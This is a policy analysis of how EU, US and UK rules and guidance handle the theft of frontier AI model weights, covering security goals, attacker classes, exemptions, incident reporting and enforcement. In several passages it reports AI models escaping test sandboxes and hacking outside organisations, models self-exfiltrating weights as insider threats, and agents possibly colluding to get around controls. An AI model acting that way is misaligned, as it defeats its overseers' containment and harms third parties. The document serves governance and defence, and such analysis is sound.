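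Developers can also choose how to respond if the risk is too high. Measure 4.2 mentions restricting the release, withdrawing the model and adding safety or security mitigations. Better filters might be enough against ordinary misuse, but not against theft. Even if the imagined developer kept the model off the market, it would still have to secure the weights better, remove the dangerous knowledge or delete the model.

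### Similar and unreleased models

Suppose the same developer releases an update that scores no higher on the relevant tests, but the developer also stores the weights in a partner's less secure data centre. Appendix 2.2 lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that it has already assessed or that was released before the Code appeared. This can exempt the developer from an independent outside evaluation, among other things.

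To qualify, the new model must not raise a materially different risk scenario or score more than negligibly higher than the reference model. There must also be no known differences in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. This list omits security mitigations, although the glossary treats safety and security mitigations as separate categories and Measure 4.1 names both.

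Under a literal reading of the test, two models could therefore count as equally safe even though one is much easier to steal. A catch-all condition limits this problem, because the developer must also have no "other reasonable grounds" to believe that the risk has materially increased. Moving the weights to a poorly guarded data centre would be such a ground, at least for a developer that accepts that theft contributes to the risk. A developer that left theft out of its original assessment might conclude that the risk had not changed. Adding "and security" to the list would fix this.

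A larger gap is that the Act, and therefore the Code, does not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own research, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes. For models that a developer plans to release, Measure 1.2 also requires continuous assessment during development, but the tests can be lighter. The full assessment is due only before release, by which time the weights may have been on the developer's servers for months.

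### Guidance and legal commentary

The European Commission's guidance so far focuses on questions other than weight theft. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines that accompany the Code mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* deals with the qualifications and independence of outside testers. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

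Signatories also discuss the Code with the AI Office in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the 17 July meeting, where the AI Office explained how developers can use data on a model's use after release to improve their risk assessments. To find traces of a stolen copy, a developer would have to look elsewhere, for example in the software repositories, known malware and public forums that Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring.

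The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer accept more risk if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's summary of the meeting does not mention theft, but developers could make a similar argument about it, claiming that a stolen model adds little risk because a comparable one is already available. If the AI Office treated that argument the same way, developers would have to support it with more than a reference to a competitor's release.

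In April 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* introduced a commentary that starts with the chapter of the Act containing Article 55. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". *Global AI Governance Overview* says the Code gives developers too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working risk management system.

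The AI Office could settle the matter without changing the Act. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027. Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy of the choices behind developers' safety claims, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. If the taxonomy covered theft, a developer would have to disclose whether it had assumed that the weights could be stolen, estimated the chance of theft, or left theft out of its assessment.

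## What the EU Code of Practice asks of weight security

A developer that relies on filters and account bans also has to keep its weights secret. The Code covers weight security separately from the risk assessment. Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable.

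In practice, a developer has to do five things:

1. judge whether the risk from theft is acceptable, using the same criteria as for its other systemic risks;
2. set a Security Goal, which names the attackers it wants its security to stop;
3. put in place the measures in Appendix 4, or others that achieve the same objectives, and anything else the goal requires;
4. check that its security meets the goal;
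5. describe all this to the AI Office in the Model Report.

The duty to protect the weights lasts until they are public or the developer has securely deleted them, so taking a model off the market does not end it. A half-trained model may have weaker protection than a finished one, because Measure 6.2 lets developers phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable.

### Which attackers the developer has to stop

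Developers write their own Security Goal, but Measure 6.1 requires it to cover at least "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors".

The glossary defines the first group as operations by non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million. The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. This fits OC3 on RAND's scale, which includes criminal syndicates and industrial spies. SL3 security should stop operations of this class. An OC5 operation, which only the most capable states can mount, has about a hundred times as many people and a thousand times the budget.

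The definition is specific enough that a developer could test its defences by giving ten good hackers EUR 1 million and several months to try to reach the weights, although one failed attempt would be weak evidence that the next would fail too. Some of the definition's exclusions are odd. It excludes a criminal group that spends EUR 5 million and a ten-person team that works for a government, even though defences that stop a criminal team of that size should also stop the government's team.

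**Insider threats** are hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. Examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. The definition sets no limit on budget or skill and does not depend on who sent the spy, so an agent whom a foreign intelligence service has placed in a job counts as an insider. The definition also covers accidental leaks.

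A model that copies its own weights out of the company counts as an insider too, so a signatory cannot set a Security Goal that covers only theft by humans. Appendix 4 requires signatories to run models in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep them from reaching other systems. The break-ins of 2026 showed how easily a sandbox can fail, though no weights got out.

### Where states come in

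Commitment 6 doesn't mention states as attackers. The Security Goal can cover them only as "other expected threat actors", a term that the glossary doesn't define. Under the glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum, so a developer that expects states to attack must name them in its goal. But the Code doesn't specify who has to expect the attack, on what evidence, or how likely it has to be.

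A leading developer would find it hard to argue that it expects no attacks by states. Experts told RAND that states were targeting American AI capabilities, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to resist espionage. Measure 6.1 also requires developers to take into account the current and expected capabilities of their models, and more capable models are more attractive targets.

Read strictly, this would require leading developers to stop attackers they currently cannot stop. Reviewers place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and Anthropic's risk report puts state attackers with new zero-day attacks outside the scope of its safeguards. If such a company named every state in its Security Goal, it would have to admit that it did not meet the goal.

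A developer could avoid this by distinguishing state operations by effort, as RAND does. The developer might name routine operations in its goal but leave out a government's top-priority ones, on the grounds that it doesn't expect to be the target of one. Measure 6.1 doesn't rule this out. The AI Office could reasonably ask why it doesn't expect to be a target, especially if the developer tells investors or governments that its models are strategically important.

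### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 lists one or more measures for each security objective. Measure 6.2 lets a developer replace a measure, for example because its systems work differently, but the replacement must achieve the same objective. The developer must justify the change in its Model Report.

| Part | Objective | Main measures | Where the duty is softer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Keep intruders out of the company's network | Multi-factor login; email filters; rules for portable drives; regular updates | – |
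| 4.2 | Track and protect every copy of the weights | Register of all copies; alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption; confidential computing; restricted data centres | Encryption in storage and transit, and confidential computing, "as appropriate" |
| 4.3 | Limit access through software that reaches the weights | Approval only for necessary people and programs, with a check at least every six months; code reviews; output limits | – |
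| 4.4 | Stop insiders, including the model | Background checks; staff training; sandboxes; checks for tampering with training data | – |
| 4.5 | Confirm that security meets the goal | Outside reviews; red-teaming; bug bounties; integrity tests of staff; intrusion detection; a response team | Outside reviews only if internal expertise is inadequate; reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties "as appropriate" |

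The developer first judges what is "appropriate", and the AI Office can only challenge that judgement afterwards. This softer wording makes sense for confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4 and in 2024 considered unready for production. It is harder to justify for encrypting stored weights, which is ordinary practice. The Code requires developers to ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", but "as appropriate" allows exceptions to "always".

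The weakest requirements are in Appendix 4.5, where strong ones matter most. A developer needs an independent security review only if it judges its own expertise to be inadequate. A large company with a good security team could conclude that it never needs one, so outsiders might never test whether its model could be stolen. The rules for model evaluations are stricter. Appendix 3.5 normally requires outside evaluators to test what a model can do, however skilled the company's own testers are.

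Appendix 4 is also only a minimum. It doesn't require sign-off by several people, which RAND expects at SL3, or an isolated network for the weights. A developer could therefore implement every measure in it and still fall short of its own Security Goal, particularly if that goal includes protection against a state. A developer that falls short must do more under Measure 6.2.

### What the AI Office learns

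The Model Report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal. Measure 7.3 also requires a description of how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, and gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example. A developer doesn't have to reach a particular RAND level, but it should be able to explain how its security compares.

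Under Measure 7.4, a signatory must attach any available reports from outside security reviews to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, except for redactions required by national security law. It should therefore be able to see whether the signatory's Security Goal covers state attackers, even if the public summary leaves this out.

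Developers' safety frameworks must also describe in general terms which security measures they would need at each risk tier, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. If a company expects to need protection against state attackers in a year, the AI Office can check its progress against that date. Under Measure 1.3, a company must reassess its framework if its security has become, or is likely to become, materially less effective.

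### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, because a thief would gain nothing from stealing it. For such a model, T, the extra harm after a theft in the formula for yearly risk, is close to zero, so the chance of theft hardly affects the yearly risk.

This exemption makes sense only if the open model is better at whatever makes the closed one dangerous, and the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count. Suppose a company has a closed model that is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but better at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is quite possible, because Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. If the comparison is based on general ability, the closed model is exempt, even though a thief could use it for attacks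 that the open model couldn't carry out.

If a closed model must instead be worse than the open one at everything, hardly any model qualifies, since most models are best at something. The most sensible reading is that the closed model must be worse at every skill that contributes to a systemic risk, but can be better at unrelated skills such as writing poetry. The Code's recitals support this reading by calling for an interpretation focused on systemic risk. The drafters could have specified which capabilities to compare, as they did in Appendix 2.2, which requires a developer comparing two models to test both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.

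It is also difficult to decide which version of the closed model to compare. For this exemption, the glossary defines "model" as a single version. A version that refuses dangerous requests may score below an open model on a biology test, while the helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse, scores above it. The helpful-only version is the right one to compare because a thief can remove the refusals. A careful developer would also remove the open model's refusals before testing it.

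The exemption also covers more models over time. If open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, a closed model might need protection under Commitment 6 for only about a year. Its developer could then relax security without breaching the Code, although it would probably still want to keep the weights from competitors. Read literally, the exemption applies even if the better model was made available illegally. If a thief published one company's strongest model, every weaker model at other companies could become exempt.

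### How the drafts changed

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level. Its drafters explained that they had added a level because people who commented on the first draft wanted more concrete rules. They expected feedback on the level they chose. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, kept SL3 and somewhat strengthened the commitment.

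| Version | Minimum | Protection against states |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | No specific level | – |
| Second draft | In line with RAND SL3 | SL4 or above "encouraged" if the developer expects attacks by states |
| Third draft | "At least" RAND SL3 or equivalent | A commitment to achieve higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as set out in the detailed measures |
| Final Code | A Security Goal that covers the glossary's outside attackers and insiders | Required in the goal if states are "expected" attackers |

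The final Code no longer requires any RAND level, but signatories must still aim to stop roughly the same criminals and insiders as under the third draft. The outside attacker described in the Code's glossary is the kind that SL3 should stop.

But the developer and anyone checking its work lost a shared standard for judging its security. SL3 comes with benchmark measures and a threshold for success, since RAND defines it as security that can "likely" stop the attackers in question. A Security Goal specifies the attackers but not how reliably the developer must stop them. A developer that thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping out a ten-person team could describe that team as one its measures are "intended to protect against", and the AI Office would have to base any objection on the word "adequate".

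The change appears in a template that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote to help developers draft their safety frameworks. The version based on the Code's third draft called for "at least RAND SL3 security goals" and stronger security for riskier models. In August 2025, METR (2025) updated the template to follow the final Code.

Several specific measures also became weaker between the second draft and the final text. The second draft called for frequent reviews by an accredited third party, while the final text makes an exception for companies with good internal expertise. The final text also added the words "as appropriate" to the requirement to encrypt stored weights. The second draft required developers to store weights on dedicated devices and to protect unreleased research insights as well as the weights, but Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 of the final text contain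 neither requirement. The second draft applied its security measures to every copy and version of the unreleased weights of a model with systemic risk, while the final text exempts models weaker than an open one.

Other parts became stronger. The second draft listed only background checks and training as protections against insiders. The final Code adds sandboxes for models, checks for tampering with training data, and integrity tests of staff.

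Some companies and associations had asked for more flexibility. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the rules for protecting stored weights overly prescriptive. It recommended measures based on risk and outcomes, with technical standards supplying the details. It did not specifically object to SL3. The final Code moved closer to this recommendation by attaching an objective to each measure and allowing substitutes, though the paper may not have caused the change.

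Dropping the fixed level is defensible because a company may find a better way than RAND's to stop the same attackers. But the drafters could have required security "likely to stop" the attackers in the glossary, which would have given the AI Office a common minimum to enforce without binding developers to RAND's list.

### How safeguards depend on secure weights

A developer's claims about its filters, monitoring and account bans all depend on Commitment 6. The risks from ordinary use of the service and the risks from theft must each be acceptable, so a developer can't make up for poor weight security with excellent filters. Measure 4.2 does not allow a developer to proceed if it cannot bring the risk from theft down to an acceptable level.

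This looks like a proof-of-security rule, since the developer may rely on its safeguards as long as it protects the weights adequately. However, the developer sets most of that standard when it writes the Security Goal. The requirement that the risk from theft be acceptable works more like an expected-risk rule, and it also covers attackers the goal doesn't name.

The difference matters for the imagined developer from the discussion of the Code's risk assessment. It put the yearly chance of a major attack at 0.1% with its public service and 5% if the unprotected model were freely available, and it accepted up to 0.3%. Suppose criminals and insiders have a 0.5% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and states have a 6% chance. If the Security Goal covers only criminals and insiders, theft by them adds 0.5% × 5% = 0.025%, for a total of 0.125%, and the model looks safe enough to release.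 Theft by states adds another 0.3%, which brings the total to 0.425% and makes the risk unacceptable. (As before, the example assumes that any thief publishes the weights at once. A state would probably keep them, which would lower the figure.)

Such a developer might meet its Security Goal and still breach Commitment 6, because theft by a state is also "model theft". It could reply that Commitment 6 requires protection "as specified in the Measures", so a developer that sets a proper goal and meets it has complied. Even then, Commitment 4 separately requires all systemic risks from the model to be acceptable. The better view is therefore that a developer whose goal leaves out states must still consider theft by states in its risk assessment.

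In practice, the Code only loosely connects risk assessment to weight security. It does not require a developer that misses its Security Goal to recalculate its risks without the filters. The Code's tests of how well mitigations work (Appendix 3.3) cover safety measures but not security measures.

### Reporting a theft

If someone steals the weights, the developer must report it to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of the theft, barring exceptional circumstances. Measure 9.3 sets this deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The only shorter deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers have ten days to report a death caused by a model.

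The definition of exfiltration covers both unauthorised access to the weights in their secure storage and their transfer out of it, whether by a person or by the model itself. An intruder who reaches the weights without copying them therefore triggers the duty. A reasonable suspicion of a serious breach also triggers it, which matters because a company may find signs of an intruder long before it can establish what the intruder took.

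The first report must cover what happened and when, which model was involved, the harm, and what the developer has done or plans to do. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A stolen copy may remain in use for years, but the incident can count as resolved much sooner, because under the glossary's definition the developer need only have taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks.

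The five-day deadline starts when the developer learns of the breach, so it gives little protection against the most skilled thieves, whom a company may not notice for a long time, or at all. A failed attempt would normally count as a "near miss", which has no five-day deadline but can require the developer to update its Model Report.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act, but may show by other means that they do.

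The first test of these powers concerns models that broke out of test environments, not stolen weights. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office had found them insufficient.

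By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not opened a formal investigation as of 6 December.

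Weight security could come up in these cases even though no weights are known to have been exfiltrated. The failed sandboxes are the kind of measure that Appendix 4.4 prescribes to stop models from copying themselves. The December security reviews give the AI Office another reason to look closely, because the minimum Security Goal covers much the same attackers as SL3. The reviews do not prove a breach, but the AI Office can demand the internal evidence that the reviewers reportedly lacked.

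The companies may argue that the Act's research exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers contested the Act's reach. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, the Commission would have stronger grounds to ask how developers protect the weights of models still in testing. If the exemption applies, a developer might not have to answer for the security of its newest weights until it prepares to release the model.

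## What American and British government guidance says about theft

American and British authorities have dealt with weight theft mainly in voluntary guidance. The most relevant American text is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model whose abilities could seriously threaten security or public safety.

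The 2025 draft covers a model even if its dangerous abilities appear only after an easy modification, and even if its developer has added technical safeguards for users, such as refusals or filters. The developer still has considerable freedom to decide how much theft matters.

### Securing the weights before building the model

Objective 3 of the 2025 draft is to protect a model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)", and it consists of two practices. Under Practice 3.1, a developer assesses whether unauthorised access would create or significantly increase the risk of misuse and, if so, estimates that risk. NIST suggests considering the motives and skill of likely attackers, threats from insiders, and how well the company follows established security standards. Where relevant, the developer can also use red teams and penetration tests. To assess the harm attackers could do, the developer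 draws on an earlier step, in which it lists who might misuse the model and how. The estimate therefore requires both the chance of theft (p in the formula for yearly risk) and the harm that follows (T).

In Practice 3.2, NIST recommends security measures that include defences against the transfer of very large files, limits on which employees can reach the weights, and controls that require two people to act together. Its fifth recommendation is that a developer should build a model that "relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk" only after sufficiently reducing the risk of unauthorised access. If the developer learns that this risk has increased, it should adjust or halt further development until the risk is under control.

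This is a proof-of-security rule. A model relies on confidentiality if it would be too dangerous for outsiders to have the weights, for example because only filters keep customers away from its knowledge of pathogens. The developer may depend on those filters only if it deals with the risk of theft before development. This early deadline makes sense because someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist.

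However, halting development only keeps the company from making a more dangerous model. The weights it already has are as exposed as before, and the recommendation does not mention moving them to safer storage or deleting them.

NIST also lets developers decide what "sufficiently mitigated" means. The recommendation does not define the term, name the attackers that security must stop, or set a minimum such as SL3. Suppose a company with security at about SL3 plans to train a model that could help novices make a known biological weapon. The company can probably go ahead if it only has to keep the weights from criminals, but if it also has to keep them from states, it should improve its security before training the model. The wording supports both readings, and no regulator has to choose between them because the guidance is voluntary.

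Practice 3.2 calls for security "to the extent possible" and in proportion to the risk. The fifth recommendation has no such qualification, so, read on its own, it means that a developer should wait if even the best available security is not good enough.

Once the developer has met this condition, the decision to release the model depends little on the risk of theft. Under Objective 5, the developer assesses the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, considering how many people the planned release would reach and what access they would have. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers may find new ways to misuse the model or get around its safeguards. It doesn't give theft as a reason for the margin, whereas the margin in the EU Code explicitly covers uncertainty about security.

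The 2025 draft contains no advice on reporting a theft either. Practice 7.3 recommends disclosing incidents of misuse, but a company that discovers a break-in may not know of any misuse. Under the EU Code, the company would have five days to report the breach.

NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, such as breaking into a server to copy the weights, from unauthorised use, such as jailbreaking a model through an ordinary account. Objective 3 covers only unauthorised access, which includes obtaining anything that substantially helps someone recreate the model, such as its code. Distillation is harder to classify. A rival that trains a model on answers obtained through its own account seems to be misusing legitimate access, but in Practice 3.2, NIST also recommends defences against "extraction attacks", which can work through ordinary requests.

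### Testing at each level of access

Practice 4.2 of the 2025 draft covers red-teaming of safeguards. NIST advises developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from limited use through the developer's interface to possession of the code and parameters, including the weights. Developers then determine the lowest level of access at which the red team achieves its goal. Developers can also test the model without safeguards, with safeguards and as part of a finished product.

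The result shows how much safety depends on keeping the weights secret. Suppose a red team tries to get working instructions for a dangerous procedure. If it succeeds through the public interface, the developer has to fix its safeguards, however well it protects the weights. If the team succeeds only with the weights, the safeguards work only while the weights stay secret. If it fails even with the weights, the developer has some evidence that the model's safety doesn't depend on secrecy, though a better team might still succeed.

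A red team could find out whether a model needs secure weights, but it can test only a model that exists, and the developer is supposed to secure the weights before building it. NIST tries to solve this in Practice 1.1 by having developers forecast a planned model's abilities from similar models already in use. If the forecast is uncertain, they should consider testing more often during development. A developer might therefore train a model part of the way, discover a dangerous ability, and only then have reason to stop until its security improves.

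NIST also advises testers to get the best performance out of a model, including by fine-tuning it, and to allow for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's. That gap may be large after a theft. But NIST asks developers only to "consider" the different levels of access, and Objective 4, which contains these practices, is about the risks of deploying a model. A developer could run all the tests without estimating how much harm a stolen copy might do.

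### Different advice for biology and hacking

The 2025 draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state attacker: organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. Developers can compare these attackers by their scientific skill, time, access to materials, and ability to obtain and use AI models. NIST counts the potential to steal weights as part of the ability to obtain and use models, along with fine-tuning on private data and getting around safeguards.

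In the same appendix, NIST says developers can manage many of these risks with basic access restrictions and identity checks, which keep out unsophisticated people. It says they may not need the highest level of protection for the weights unless they identify a risk from sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. This is reasonable if the people who could steal the model are the same people who would misuse it. But a copy stolen by a state could leak to others, and a developer will miss that risk if it considers only whether the state itself would use the model for a biological attack.

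NIST recognises that theft weakens one of the more durable safeguards. It suggests leaving some biological material, such as data on viruses and toxins, out of the training data, but warns that someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing material.

The appendix on hacking is stricter. NIST points out that people who want to misuse a model for cyberattacks may also be able to get access to it by hacking. Where a break-in would undermine the assumptions behind their safeguards, developers should therefore consider whether their security can keep out the attackers they have identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". NIST's example of such an assumption is that people can reach the model only through the developer's interface. Every closed developer that relies on filters and account bans makes a similar assumption.

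The two appendices are hard to apply separately, because a model such as Mythos 5.1 stores its knowledge of biology and hacking in the same weights. If the hacking risk calls for protecting those weights against states, the biological knowledge gets the same protection. The relaxed advice matters only for a model that is dangerous in biology but of little use for hacking, and few of the strongest general-purpose models are likely to fit that description.

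NIST also suggests giving defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws, so they can repair some flaws before attackers start looking for them. A thief who took the weights during this period would get the model before the repairs were finished. The appendix lists slow patching and old systems that nobody can update as limits of this strategy, but it does not mention theft as one.

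NIST's method for estimating harm could be useful for assessing a stolen model. The developer starts with the damage a type of cyberattack already does and estimates how much the model would add. In NIST's example, automation saves attackers 20% of the time each attack takes. They can then carry out 25% more attacks in the same time, which adds 25% to the damage. NIST cautions that the real effect could be smaller or larger, since additional targets may be harder to break into and cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

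After a theft, the estimate also depends on who has the copy. If a single group that causes 2% of the existing damage has it, the theft adds 0.25 × 2% = 0.5% to the total. If the thief publishes the weights, the increase could approach 25%.

### What changed between the drafts

In the 2024 draft, Objective 3 was "Manage the risks of model theft". NIST later renamed the objective and changed its advice more than what it covers, which stayed much the same because NIST had defined "model theft" in almost the same way as it later defined "unauthorised access".

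| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security before development | In the statement of Objective 3 | In the fifth recommendation under Practice 3.2 |
| Estimating the risk | Combine the model's expected dangerous abilities with the probability of theft | Estimate the risk from unauthorised access, with no set way of combining the two |
| When development can resume | When the developer is adequately managing the risk and it is within the developer's own thresholds | When the developer is adequately managing the risk |
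| Measuring abilities | Assess what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools | Get the best performance from the model; no mention of an attacker with the weights |
| If other safeguards are not enough | Change the plan or don't develop the model | Change the plan, and delay development if necessary |

The 2024 draft came closer to an expected-risk rule. The imagined developer from the discussion of the EU Code accepts a yearly risk of up to 0.3%. A 10% chance of theft would by itself add 0.5%, so under this draft the developer should have changed its plans or halted. Under the 2025 draft, it would still estimate the risk, but it could decide it had "sufficiently mitigated" the risk without comparing the estimate with any limit.

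Developers set their own limits under the 2024 draft too, so a careless company could have chosen a very high one. But NIST suggested documenting the limit, which would have given outsiders something to check if the company shared it.

The 2025 draft also weakens the advice on measuring abilities. A developer that followed the 2024 draft had to imagine an attacker who already had the weights. The 2025 draft keeps this attacker only in the red-teaming practice, where having the weights is one of several levels of access to consider.

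NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the 2025 draft, does not explain these changes. It lists new appendices, advice for more kinds of company, more attention to open models and a stronger emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. If risk is measured this way, theft matters less once comparable open-weight models are available.

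### What commenters asked for

Schuett and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, objected to the 2024 draft's use of risk thresholds for theft. They regard theft as a risk factor, something that makes harm more likely, and want to reserve the term "risk threshold" for the harm itself. The distinction matters because no single limit on the chance of theft can suit both harmless and dangerous models. The 2025 draft avoids this problem in Practice 3.1, which is to assess how much unauthorised access would increase the risk of misuse.

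They also wanted developers to plan physical security together with cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and to choose computing providers that keep weights safe. A poorly chosen provider might expose a developer to side-channel attacks, in which an intruder works out secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use. The 2025 draft mentions physical security and encourages computing providers to protect weights in proportion to the risk. It leaves out their suggestion that companies distinguish between safety incidents and security incidents in their reports, which would have given companies an obvious place to report a theft.

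The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, supported NIST's advice on insiders in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) and asked NIST to recognise that a model could itself be an insider threat. It worried that autonomous agents might move beyond their intended tasks and even work with other agents to get around controls, and it called this an underdeveloped area of research. A year later, models from several companies had broken out of their test environments. The EU Code already counts AI systems among possible insiders.

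The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) puts risk thresholds first among the five changes it requests. A threshold would make Objective 3 easier to apply, because a developer could compare its estimate of the risk from theft with a stated limit.

### The draft's status and newer American guidance

NIST accepted comments on the 2025 draft until 15 March of that year and appears not to have issued a final version. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) saying that the guide was still an active initiative as of August 2025, but this is weak evidence of its status in late 2026. The draft cites as part of its basis President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after NIST published the draft. It also cites a law on national AI research, so the revocation did not by itself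 end the project.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In October 2026, the institute joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices, set out in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

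The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. This definition would include a model copying its own weights out of a company. It would not include theft by a hacker, even if a model helped on the hacker's instructions, because the agencies exclude actions directed by an "adversarial source".

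On a model's own escape, NIST, NSA and CISA go further than the 2025 draft. They say companies should watch for unexpected activity, be able to shut it down, verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, and notify the government. None of this guidance settles how a company should count possible escape when it assesses a model's risk before release.

A month earlier, the NSA, CISA and FBI had published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that has little bearing on weight theft. The Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, spread their requests across several providers and used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

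The White House has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), officials finalised it in August but had not released it by September, so the public could not yet tell whether testers following it were expected to consider stolen weights.

### British guidance and the Seoul commitments

The British government published the policy paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. *Emerging Processes* sets out nine practices for AI developers, including security, which covers the protection of model weights. Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to bring its guidance closer to this paper, for example by advising developers to state what information they will share and with whom. For theft, such a policy could settle in advance whether a company would tell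 the government about a break-in.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023 with CISA and other foreign agencies. The guidelines warn that an attacker may be able to reproduce what a model does by acquiring its weights or by sending it many requests. They give security advice for all kinds of AI systems, including those whose theft would endanger only the owner.

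At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which Britain and South Korea hosted, leading AI companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to protect unreleased weights by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. These thresholds are the levels at which risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted by Schuett and colleagues).

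The definition lets companies take their safeguards into account, so it does not require them to assume theft. It also does not specify what makes a mitigation adequate. A company could argue that its filters are adequate because customers rarely get past them, while a critic could reply that they are adequate only if the weights are also secure. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Like NIST's fifth recommendation, this promise can apply before a model exists, but it covers every severe risk and sets no separate condition for weight security.

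The UK AI Security Institute has worked on how to test safeguards against misuse, and its researchers helped write the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. That safety case leaves theft out of its calculation. A developer that follows it therefore needs a separate argument that its weights are secure, or an estimate of the risk if they are not.

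## What American laws and bills require

NIST's guidance on weight theft is voluntary, but three American states now have laws that require the largest AI developers to explain how they protect their weights. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, but its main duties begin in 2028.

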